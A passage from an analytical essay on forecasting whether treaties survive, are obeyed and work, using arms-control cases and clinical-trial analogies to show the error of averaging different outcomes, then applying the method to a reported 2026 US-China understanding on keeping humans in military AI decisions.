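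The treaty still played some part, however. When Nixon announced his decision, he also endorsed a British draft of the convention, so the negotiations and the American decision influenced each other. The treaty could also have prevented a later president from restarting the weapons program.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two explanations:

- Records of internal decisions. If the treaty mattered, officials who rejected or closed a programme should have cited its legal or diplomatic cost. If low military value was the reason, the papers should be about weather, delivery and alternatives. American records from 1969 are largely open, but the State Department says that Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme.
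- The timing of closures. Programmes that ended shortly before or after a state joined would favour the treaty, while closures that followed a change of regime, as in South Africa, would point to something else.
- Restarts. A government that gave up the weapons for military reasons should have reconsidered when genetic engineering made them more practical. If officials looked at the idea again and dropped it because of the convention, that would be strong evidence of an effect.
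- Weapons that no treaty bans. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Several states experimented with them from the 1940s onwards, and no state is known to have used one in war. They failed to spread without a treaty, so biological weapons might have too.

Comparing members with non-members is less useful because few states remain outside and they did not stay out at random. Egypt, Israel and Syria all face regional rivals and have linked membership to other weapons.

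On the present evidence, the convention probably had a modest effect. It meant that a government running an open programme would face serious consequences, and it gave governments that had stopped a reason not to resume, but it did not stop the governments that most wanted the weapons. The radiological comparison is a good reason not to attribute the absence of biological arsenals entirely to the convention.

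### Four contrasting agreements

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By the June 1991 deadline, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them under intrusive inspection. This is about as clear a change in behaviour as an arms treaty can produce, even though a thaw in relations made it possible. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of breaches. The United States withdrew in August 2019, which ended the treaty. A dataset of treaty survival would record a failure after 31 years, although the destruction of the missiles was permanent.

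SALT II never entered into force. US President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, but Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments nevertheless kept to most of its limits. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The United States did not exceed a limit until November 1986, after the treaty's planned expiry date, when it equipped one more bomber with cruise missiles. Compliance was incomplete, since the Soviet Union never made the cut of roughly 250 missile launchers and bombers that ratification would have required, and the United States also accused it of testing a prohibited new missile. The limits left room for both arsenals to grow, so the effect was probably small. A study that begins its records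 at entry into force would omit SALT II.

The parties to the Kellogg-Briand Pact renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The pact took effect in July 1929 and remains in force, but it failed to restrain Japan from invading Manchuria in 1931, Italy from invading Ethiopia in 1935, or Germany from invading Poland in 1939. All three were parties. In *The Internationalists* (2017), the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue that the pact nonetheless worked over a longer period, because it removed the legal right to keep conquered territory, and conquest became much rarer after 1945. The decline is real, but nuclear weapons, American alliances and the United Nations Charter arrived at the same time. Hathaway and Shapiro's account of how the law changed is plausible, but it is harder to establish how many wars that change prevented.

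New START lost its verification in stages. The two governments paused on-site inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, that year's US report still found both in full compliance. Russia suspended the data exchange in 2023 but said it would observe the limits, and the United States considered the suspension "legally invalid", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). In January 2025 the US State Department reported that it could not give totals for Russian forces without Russia's data. So compliance with the limits became harder to verify over the treaty's last three years, whether or not it declined.

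New START's limits could have outlived the treaty, as SALT II's did. In September 2025, Putin proposed that both sides keep to them for another year. President Trump did not take up the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The United States objected to Russia's breach, but it also argued, in a statement to the Conference on Disarmament (2026), that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense while China was building up its arsenal.

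Each score needs a date, because several of these agreements would have received a different one a few years earlier:

| Agreement | Formal survival | Compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | In force since March 1975, with no exits by December 2026 | Major Soviet violation, admitted in 1992; two parties in violation in 2024, by US findings | Probably modest, as of 2026 |
| INF Treaty | Ended August 2019 | Missiles eliminated by June 1991; US accused Russia of violation from 2014 | Strong by June 1991 |
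| SALT II | Signed June 1979, never in force | Most limits observed until November 1986 | Probably small, 1979 to 1986 |
| Kellogg-Briand Pact | In force since July 1929 | Major breaches in 1931, 1935 and 1939 | Little or none by 1939; disputed after 1945 |
| New START | Expired February 2026 | Full in 2020; Russia in breach of data duties from 2023 | Uncertain, as of February 2026 |

Of the five agreements, only the BWC and the Kellogg-Briand Pact are still in force, and their parties committed the gravest breaches. Five hand-picked cases cannot establish a general pattern, but there is reason to expect that some treaties will last a long time and still be seriously violated.

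### Leaving or cheating

A government that no longer wants to obey a treaty rule can withdraw from the treaty, or stay and break the rule secretly. Withdrawing lets it act openly, but releases the other parties from their promises to it and may lead to sanctions or a loss of goodwill. If it stays and cheats, it keeps the benefits of membership unless it is caught.

Suppose breaking the rule is worth *V* to the government and leaving openly costs *E*. Cheating costs *S* for secrecy, plus a penalty *C* if the government is caught, which happens with probability *p*. Then:

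value of leaving = *V* − *E*

value of cheating = *V* − *S* − *pC*

Cheating is better than leaving when *S* + *pC* is less than *E*. If *E* is 10, *S* is 2 and *C* is 20, that holds for any chance of detection below 40%. The government will also compare both options with obeying the rule, which is worth zero here. If *V* is 15 and the chance of detection is 5%, cheating is worth 12 and leaving is worth 5, so the government cheats. If the chance rises to 60%, cheating is worth 1, so it leaves. If *V* were 8, leaving would always be worth less than obeying, and the government would cheat at a 5% chance of detection and obey the rule at 60%.

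Better monitoring can therefore both reduce violations and increase exits. If ten of a treaty's 100 parties want to escape a rule, nine might cheat and one might leave when monitoring is poor. With good monitoring, one might cheat, four might leave and five might comply. The exit rate would rise from 1% to 4%, while the violation rate would fall from 9% to 1%. A forecaster with only the exit data would think the treaty was in worse condition with good monitoring.

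The BWC favours cheating over leaving. A government can hide a weapons programme fairly easily because civilian laboratories use much of the same equipment and nobody inspects them, while leaving would immediately attract suspicion. The two parties to the INF Treaty appear to have made different choices. Russian leaders had complained since the mid-2000s that the treaty bound their country while its neighbours could build the same missiles. Russia stayed and cheated, if the American accusation is correct, and the United States then left openly. A count of exits would include only the American withdrawal.

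A ban on anti-personnel mines is much harder to cheat on. The 1997 convention that bans them took effect in 1999 and had about 165 parties by 2025, none of which had ever left. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five countries that border Russia decided they needed mines again. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. An army that wants to defend a long border with mines has to buy them, train soldiers to lay them and, ideally, let the potential invader know about them. Very little of this can be kept secret, especially in a democracy.

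All five governments gave the six months' notice that the convention requires. Finland complied with the treaty while it was a member, destroying more than a million mines after joining in 2012. These exits weaken the ban, because the five countries can now lawfully stockpile and lay mines. But they showed more respect for the law by withdrawing first than the Soviet Union did by staying in the BWC while violating it.

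They are also a clear case of clustered exits. If each of 165 parties independently had a 0.1% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of five or more leaving in the same year would be about one in a million. The same neighbour alarmed all five, so their exits were not independent.

Ukraine had the most urgent reason to leave, but under the convention a withdrawal by a state at war does not take effect until the conflict ends. In July 2025 Ukraine notified the UN that it was suspending the convention's operation, and other parties objected that the treaty does not allow this. Ukraine's suspension, like Russia's suspension of New START, was an open refusal to perform treaty obligations without legally leaving, so it was neither exit nor secret cheating.

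## What goes wrong when different outcomes are averaged

Few forecasters will score past treaties one at a time on all three outcomes, because averaging published rates is much quicker. Schmidt's data imply that about 99% of ratifications had not ended in a unilateral exit by 2010. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that 61% of international organizations were still alive in 2015, and Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found that states had kept 50% of their alliance commitments. The average of these figures, 70%, is a poor estimate of the chance that a new accord will succeed, because no group of treaties did any one thing 70% of the time. The average combines three different outcomes, one counted in ratifications, one in organizations and one in alliance commitments.

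### The pooling formula

A pooled forecast is a weighted average of the rates in several reference classes:

pooled forecast = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Each *r* is the rate in one class, and each *w* is the weight the forecaster gives that class. The weights cannot be negative and add up to 1. Statisticians call this weighted average a linear pool, and Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace it back to at least 1961.

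If each weight is the chance that the new accord will behave like the treaties in that class, then *w*₁*r*₁ is the chance that the accord behaves like class 1 and has the outcome recorded for that class. If the rates for all classes measure the same outcome, the terms are the chances of reaching it in different ways, so they add up to its overall probability. If the rates measure different outcomes, the terms are chances of different events, and their sum is not the probability of any of them, except by coincidence.

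The size of the error follows directly. Let *q* be the rate, in each class, of the outcome the question asks about. The correct forecast uses *q* in place of *r*, so subtracting one sum from the other gives

error = *w*₁(*r*₁ − *q*₁) + *w*₂(*r*₂ − *q*₂) + … + *w*ₙ(*r*ₙ − *q*ₙ)

Each reference class that records an outcome other than the one being forecast adds an error to the average equal to the difference between the two outcomes' rates, multiplied by the class's weight.

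### An invented example

The rates in this table are invented. Each is the share of treaties in a class that had the outcome after ten years.

| Class | Survival | Compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

A forecaster would rarely have the whole table. Suppose the only available studies cover survival in class A, compliance in class B and effectiveness in class C. With equal weights, the pooled forecast is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.20) / 3, or 0.65. How wrong that is depends on the question:

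| Question | Gap in A | Gap in B | Gap in C | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0 | +0.30 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| Compliance | +0.35 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Effectiveness | +0.65 | +0.30 | 0 | +0.32 |

The forecast is nearly right for compliance, but only because a large overestimate in A offsets a large underestimate in C. For effectiveness, the forecast is too high in both A and C, and the overall figure is almost twice the correct one. Real forecasts are also likely to overestimate effectiveness, because survival data is the easiest to find and many treaties survive without having much effect.

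The figure of 0.65 is the probability that the new accord survives if it turns out to resemble A, is obeyed if it resembles B, and works if it resembles C, a combination that no one would use as a resolution criterion.

### Why similarity weights do not help

A forecaster who distrusts a simple average may give more weight to the classes that most resemble the new accord. Suppose class A gets a weight of 0.6, and B and C get 0.2 each. The mixed figure rises from 0.65 to 0.77, but the correct figure for effectiveness falls from 0.33 to 0.32, so the error grows from 0.32 to 0.45. If the accord resembled A so closely that A should get all the weight, the forecast would be 0.95 and the correct figure 0.30.

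A forecaster can use similarity to decide which past cases to learn from, but similarity does not change what researchers recorded about those cases. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005) make this distinction explicit in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, with the example of a physician who wants to predict how a treatment will turn out for a new patient. Few past patients match the new one exactly, so she weights each by similarity in age, heart condition and other characteristics. She calculates the probability of an outcome by dividing the total weight of the patients who had it by the total weight of all past patients.

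Their formula requires every record to contain an outcome from the same list. If some records showed only whether the patient was still enrolled in the clinic, others whether the patient took the pills, and the rest whether the patient recovered, the physician could judge similarity perfectly and still not learn the chance of recovery.

Some forecasting methods include a separate step for matching outcomes. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to list past cases similar to a new conflict, rate how similar each case was, and match each case's outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. Across eight conflicts, 46% of these forecasts were accurate, compared with 32% for experts who did not use the procedure. The study tested the procedure as a whole, so it does not show how much the matching step contributed.

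Forecasters can correct a mismatched reference class if they know how far off its rate is. *combining forecasts*, a set of course notes, estimates the chance that *Will*, then Amazon's best-selling nonfiction book, would be in the top three the following week. In one reference class, all books in the top three, 5 of 15 stayed there for another week. The notes estimate that this rate is about 0.10 too low for a book in first place, so they add 0.10 before averaging it with the rates from three narrower classes. They also give more weight to the more reliable classes. The combined estimate is 0.34, compared with 0.30 from a rough weighted average.

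All four classes recorded the same outcome, so the correction only had to account for differences between books. In the treaty example, the forecaster would need to subtract 0.65 from the survival rate in class A. Calculating that number requires knowing how many of A's treaties were effective, which is the missing information. A researcher who had evaluated a fair sample of A's treaties could estimate the gap, but could instead use the sample's effectiveness rate directly.

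Using a different averaging formula does not solve the problem either. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes logarithmic pooling, which averages the logarithms of the odds. With equal weights, it gives 0.73 for the mixed rates and 0.32 for the correct effectiveness rates. The median does worse, giving 0.80 and 0.30.

### The cost in accuracy

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

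*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

Nobody can avoid the first part, because even a forecaster who knows the true chance does not know the result. The second part is the penalty for a wrong probability. Suppose the question is whether the accord will be effective, and the true chance is the proper average of 0.33:

| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.33, the average effectiveness rate | 0.22 |
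| 0.20, the effectiveness rate in class C alone | 0.24 |
| 0.50, a coin toss | 0.25 |
| 0.65, the mixed average | 0.32 |

The mixed average does worse than a coin toss. It also does worse than class C alone, so adding the studies of A and B made the forecast less accurate. With a weight of 0.6 on class A, the expected score for the mixed average rises to 0.42, while the score for the correct average stays at about 0.22.

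The same 0.65 would worsen the expected score by only 0.01 on a survival question and 0.0025 on a compliance question. A forecaster who tested the method on survival questions, which are the easiest to resolve, could therefore conclude that it works well.

### Spread that comes from definitions

Most of the apparent disagreement among the mixed rates comes from comparing different outcomes. The mixed rates run from 0.20 to 0.95, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.32. The rates for effectiveness run only from 0.20 to 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Studying more treaties would not reduce the disagreement that comes from mixing outcomes. Forecasters often treat disagreement between reference classes as a sign of uncertainty, so a forecaster using the mixed rates might overestimate the uncertainty about how the accord will fare.

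The problem is more serious when the forecast is a whole distribution, such as a range of possible emissions cuts. Wang and colleagues explain that the variance of a linear pool is the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance between their means. Disagreement therefore widens the pooled forecast even when the forecasts all concern the same quantity. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that pooling forecasts whose stated uncertainty is right on average produces an underconfident forecast, and more so as disagreement grows. When the forecasts also define the outcome differently, the pooled forecast widens further for reasons unrelated to how treaties behave.

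### Different horizons and units

Even an average of two survival rates may mislead if the rates cover different periods. Suppose treaties in two classes both have a hazard of 2% a year, but a study of one class reports survival after five years (90%) and a study of the other reports survival after fifty (36%). The average, 63%, would understate ten-year survival, which is 82% in both classes.

*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) gives the formula for pooling survival curves, which evaluates every curve at the same time *t*. When a study reports survival at only one date, a forecaster can convert the rate to another date by assuming a constant hazard. The ten-year rate is then the five-year rate squared, or the fifty-year rate raised to the power of one-fifth. Both give 82% here. The conversion is less reliable for treaties whose hazard changes,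 such as the ILO conventions that allow exit only in certain years.

Compliance and effectiveness also need dates, because deadlines can be years away and effects can be slow to appear.

The units also have to match. In the earlier example of a treaty with 100 parties, averaging the 99% for a given party with the 37% for all of them would give 68%, which is wrong for both the single party and the whole group. Many measures of effectiveness are not probabilities. Fuhrmann and Lupu's 83% for the NPT is a reduction in risk, so a forecaster who pooled it as 0.83 would be treating the size of an effect as the chance that a treaty has one.

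### Multiplying the rates

A forecaster may want to know the chance that an accord will survive, be obeyed and change conduct. Multiplying the three averages from the invented example gives 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.33, or about 0.175. This is correct only if the outcomes are independent, meaning that knowing one would not change the chance of the others.

Without that assumption, the averages leave a wide range. Imagine 60 treaties, of which 45 survive, 42 are obeyed and 20 are effective:

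- At most, all 20 effective treaties also survive and are obeyed. The joint rate is then 20 out of 60, or 0.33.
- At least, none do. Fifteen treaties end and 18 are violated. If these are different treaties, 33 have failed on one count or the other, and all 20 effective treaties could be among them. The joint rate is then 0.

Assuming independence gives a figure near the middle of this range, but the assumption is not neutral. Compliance and effectiveness will coincide less often than independence implies if governments comply mainly with shallow treaties, but the outcomes will coincide more often if governments that are serious about cooperation keep, obey and benefit from the same treaties. Independence is also ambiguous when there are several classes, because multiplying the rates within each class and then averaging the results gives 0.161 instead of 0.175.

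A better method is to multiply conditional rates. Suppose 75% of treaties survive, 80% of the survivors are obeyed, and 40% of those are effective. The probability that a treaty survives, is obeyed and is effective is then 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.40, or 0.24. This calculation doesn't assume that the outcomes are independent, but it requires studies that recorded all three for the same treaties, rather than separate studies of each.

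Requiring the treaty to still be in force also excludes some of the best cases, such as the INF Treaty and the alliances that served their purpose and ended on schedule. If 8 of the 20 effective treaties in the example had achieved their purpose and expired, the joint rate could not exceed 12 out of 60, or 0.20. Those eight would count as failures, along with treaties that never achieved anything.

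Early endings can also make compliance look better. A treaty that ends in its fourth year cannot be violated in its eighth, so a class in which many treaties end early may have few recorded violations. This is another case of competing risks. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* (Dayan, Grant and colleagues, 2024) discusses such risks in clinical trials, where a patient who dies can no longer have a heart attack.

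### Composite endpoints in clinical trials

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem in detail. Many trials use a composite endpoint, which counts a patient who has any one of several outcomes. This produces more events, so a trial needs fewer patients and less time. Treaty forecasters have a similar motive for mixing outcomes, because studies of effectiveness are scarce.

The DREAM trial tested whether the drug rosiglitazone could prevent type 2 diabetes in people at high risk. Its composite endpoint was diabetes or death. As Baracaldo-Santamaría, Feliciano-Alfonso and colleagues (2023), in *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research*, report, 11.6% of patients on the drug reached the endpoint, compared with 26.0% on placebo:

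| Outcome | Rosiglitazone | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes or death | 11.6% | 26.0% |
| Diabetes | 10.6% | 25.0% |
| Death | 1.1% | 1.3% |

Almost the whole difference was in diabetes, and the trial found no clear effect on deaths, but a reader who saw only the first row might think the drug saved lives.

Composites can also hide opposite effects. In a trial of two anticoagulants during heart procedures, 8.3% of patients on bivalirudin and 8.7% of those on heparin reached a composite endpoint, so the drugs looked about equal. But major bleeding was less common with bivalirudin (3.1% against 4.6%), while heart attacks were somewhat more common (5.6% against 4.8%). Better monitoring of a treaty could similarly reduce violations but lead some governments to leave, and an average of survival and compliance might then barely change.

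Baracaldo-Santamaría and colleagues recommend that the components of a composite outcome matter about equally to patients, occur about equally often, and respond similarly to the treatment. The composite in the HOPE trial of the heart drug ramipril did well on these three tests. It combined heart attack, stroke and death from cardiovascular causes, and the drug reduced each of them by between 20% and 32%, so the composite reduction of 22% was a fair summary. A composite of treaty survival, compliance and effectiveness would be much harder to defend on any of the three tests.

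The most common component of a combined outcome tends to dominate the result, and it is often the least important one. *Sample size requirement in trials that use the composite endpoint* reviewed 63 cardiovascular trials and found that revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow, had a higher event rate and a larger treatment effect than death or heart attack. European and American drug regulators therefore ask researchers to analyse each component separately. Similarly, Cochrane's *Synthesizing the results of included studies* requires that reviewers pool studies only if, among other things, their outcomes are similar enough to give a meaningful answer.

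A mixed treaty rate, unlike a trial composite, combines outcomes from different groups of cases. The invented treaty forecast took survival from one class of treaties, compliance from another and effectiveness from a third. "Diabetes or death" is a real event, and the researchers recorded both parts for the same patients, so a reader can separate them afterwards. Reporting the treaty components separately would expose the mistake, but readers still would not know how effective classes A and B were.

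### Surrogate outcomes

Using survival in place of effectiveness more closely resembles the use of surrogate endpoints in medicine. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that researchers use in place of an outcome patients care about, such as a heart attack. Rosiglitazone is also an example of this, since regulators first approved it because it lowered blood glucose. Later trials found that it did not reduce cardiovascular risk and that more patients went to hospital with heart failure, according to Ciani, Manyara and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate endpoints in trials*.

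A surrogate can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign, so doctors expected drugs that suppress them to prevent deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes the CAST trial, which tested this in 1,498 patients. The investigators stopped the trial after an average follow-up of ten months because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo.

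Beyond these individual cases, Ciani and colleagues cite evidence of a general bias. Trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overestimated benefits by more than 40% compared with trials that measured outcomes relevant to patients. The uncertainty range runs from 5% to about 100%, and the two groups of trials may have differed in other ways. There is no reason to think the figure would be the same for treaties, where the gap between survival and effectiveness could be much larger.

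Medicine still uses surrogates because waiting for the final outcome can take years, but agencies that decide which treatments to fund have set conditions on their use. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement* compared agencies in six European countries and found that they generally consider a surrogate only when data on the target outcome are missing or limited. Several also require scientific validation of the link between the surrogate and the target outcome, although only two specify what that involves.

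To validate survival as a measure of effectiveness, researchers would need a group of treaties for which they had measured both how long each lasted and how much it changed conduct. They would have to show that ineffective treaties end sooner than effective ones, but the Kellogg-Briand Pact has lasted for nearly a century even though it failed to prevent the wars it renounced.

### When a mixed rate does little harm

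The best defence of a rough average is that it usually beats relying on a single case or theory. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter from a forecasting course, recommends averaging over many ways of defining the reference class, so that no single set of choices dominates. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that a reference class of analogies led to better private-equity investment decisions than a few cases familiar to the decision maker. Wang and colleagues conclude that simple averages are hard to beat in forecasting more generally.

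Averaging works well when all the figures estimate the same quantity and their errors cancel. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton examined 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a competition and found that their average was very close to the true figure, because some people had guessed too high and others too low. If a third of them had written down the ox's age and another third its price, adding more guesses of the same kinds would not have brought the average closer to the weight. Likewise, a survival rate of 95% measures something other than effectiveness, so there is no reason to expect a low figure elsewhere to offset it.

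Still, the error formula shows that some mixed rates are harmless, for example when two outcomes nearly always occur together and the gap between them is therefore small. The forecasting chapter's example, from November 2021, is whether Joe Biden would still be president in November 2024. Two of its rates are the share of presidential terms that presidents completed (84%) and the chance that a man of Biden's age would live for three more years (85%). Staying alive and staying in office are different outcomes, but a living president seldom leaves early. The chapter puts the other risks, mainly assassination and resignation, at about 5.5 percentage points. If the mortality figure had a weight of one half, the error would be less than 3 points.

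A mixed rate also does little harm if the mismatched class has a small weight. Even a gap of 0.65 moves the forecast by only 6.5 points if the class has a weight of 0.10. Kidney trials show a similar pattern, although many of the individual estimates were imprecise. *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials* (Bellos, Marinaki and Benetou, 2026) compares 38 composite endpoints from eight trials with a key outcome, either kidney failure or cardiovascular death. Most composites gave an effect within about 20% of the effect on the key outcome when that outcome made up 50–75% of the events, but such agreement was less common when it made up less than a quarter.

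Finally, an error may be too small to affect a decision. If a government would sign an accord that had at least a 10% chance of working, it would sign whether the forecast was 0.33 or 0.65. If it would sign only above 50%, the mixed figure would lead it to the wrong choice. To rely on any of these exceptions, a forecaster needs at least a rough upper limit on the gap. Without one, a single class that records the right outcome, even a small one, is usually a better starting point than a larger mixture. A forecaster who has to substitute survival for effectiveness can at least state the substitution openly, give the reason for it and discuss its limitations, which is the practice that *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* promotes for trials.

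## Separate forecasts for an AI accord

On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. A forecaster might ask whether this understanding will last five years, whether both militaries will follow it, and whether it will change what they do. The forecaster cannot answer any of these questions from an average across outcomes, so each needs its own estimate from past cases coded for that outcome. Studies of AI agreements discuss many past cases, but mostly for other purposes.

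### How studies of AI agreements use precedents

Some forecasts concern the signing of an agreement, which comes before survival, compliance and effectiveness. A forecaster can estimate how long the United States and China would take to negotiate an AI treaty by averaging how long past negotiations took. These durations can be averaged because they all measure the years from the start of talks to a signature. But the average leaves out failed talks, and it does not help predict what happens after the signing. For example, the United States and Russia signed START II, a treaty to cut their nuclear arsenals, in 1993, but it never entered into force.

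*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 publications that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Failed talks feature prominently in them. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and one of the publications concludes that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. This case concerns whether rivals reach an agreement at all.

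Critics object that AI is too unlike nuclear weapons for the comparison to be useful. Hatz replies that researchers mostly use it to borrow concepts, learn what is unlikely to work, and gain a hearing for ambitious proposals, none of which requires close similarity. This reasonably defends the analogy as a source of ideas, but it does not extend to base rates. A forecaster who applies a rate from nuclear treaties to an AI accord assumes that the accord resembles those treaties in whatever makes agreements last or fail.

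Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, deal mainly with compliance. They examine five security arrangements, covering nuclear technology, strategic arms, chemical weapons, biological weapons and exports of sensitive goods, and describe noncompliance in each. The team looked for instances of noncompliance and did not count the parties that complied, so the findings do not show a violation rate of five out of five. The Chemical Weapons Convention alone has 193 members.

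The episodes also differ in kind, so a forecaster has to separate them before counting them in a base rate. Syria used chemical weapons, which broke the convention's central rule. Russia blocked updates to the export control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of exporting countries. Because the group decides by consensus, Russia may only have used a power that every member has. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran involves both exit and noncompliance. The United States left in 2018, while Iran at first kept to the limits and then reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified.

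Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification will probably be necessary for any AI agreement, because inspections have been vital to the nuclear and chemical arrangements and the Biological Weapons Convention has suffered without them. This is plausible, but five cases cannot show how much inspections add. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and inspectors confirmed the violation afterwards.

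*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to addressing effectiveness. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Inspectors could check these limits by tracking specialised chips. The draft models its articles on existing agreements but does not use their record to estimate its own chance of success.

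A treaty limiting the computation used to train AI could fail even if no party left or cheated. Better algorithms and data let a training run of a given size produce a more capable model each year. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit Scher and colleagues propose. If these improvements halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a legal training run could match DeepSeek-R1 after two years. After five years, a run at the limit could do what had once taken 32 times as much computation. The limit would still be in force, and every party might obey it, but it would no longer prevent the development its drafters wanted to stop. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose to restrict research on algorithms and to let the parties change the limits. Research is harder to monitor than chips, so the treaty's effectiveness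 could depend on the part that is hardest to verify.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Existing agreements are much more modest. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety. Officials held the first exchange in September as part of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

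Xi then visited Washington, and both governments published what they had agreed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese text is almost identical but uses "AI" instead. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, quotes both texts, which differ slightly on timing. The next exchange was due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one, so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American wording.

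The channel's purpose is clear, but Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments were still developing it on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

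Even the question "did they reach an AI agreement in September?" needs a resolution criterion. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its fact sheet a few hours later. Both accounts are defensible, because the governments had announced joint plans but no signed text on AI.

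The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent described the result in a television interview the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He gave more than one version, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

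The official Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to work together so that AI "always remains under human control", but the report does not mention an agreement on military decisions. The omission need not mean that China disputes Bessent's account, since the two governments often emphasise different things. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared their summaries of the May summit and found that they gave "strategic stability" different meanings.

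| Item | Basis | Undefined |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Written statements by both governments | What it should produce |
| Incident channel | Written statements by both governments | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's spoken account, with a general remark by Xi | Which decisions, and what human involvement means |

None of these accounts describes a legally binding commitment. Governments can bind themselves without a signed treaty, but only if they intend to. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

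### A six-step procedure

A forecaster can still produce separate estimates for an understanding as vague as this one:

1. Write a resolution criterion for each outcome.
2. Recode past cases on each outcome.
3. Match the time period and the unit.
4. Average only rates for the same outcome.
5. Link the outcomes with conditional rates where the cases allow it.
6. Report three probabilities, each with a range.

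The example below applies these steps to the Shenzhen understanding. Its codings, weights and final probabilities are illustrative judgments, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

### Resolution criteria for Shenzhen

All three criteria use the same deadline, 19 November 2031, five years after the meeting.

Formal survival does not strictly apply to an informal understanding, because it was never legally in force. Neither government has to give notice to leave it, and both could let it lapse by never mentioning it again. A workable substitute is that neither government has publicly abandoned the understanding or denied making it. This criterion counts silence as survival. A stricter one might require both governments to reaffirm the understanding in 2030 or 2031. The probability of meeting it would be much lower, since the United States will have a new president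 by then and governments seldom repeat their predecessors' pledges.

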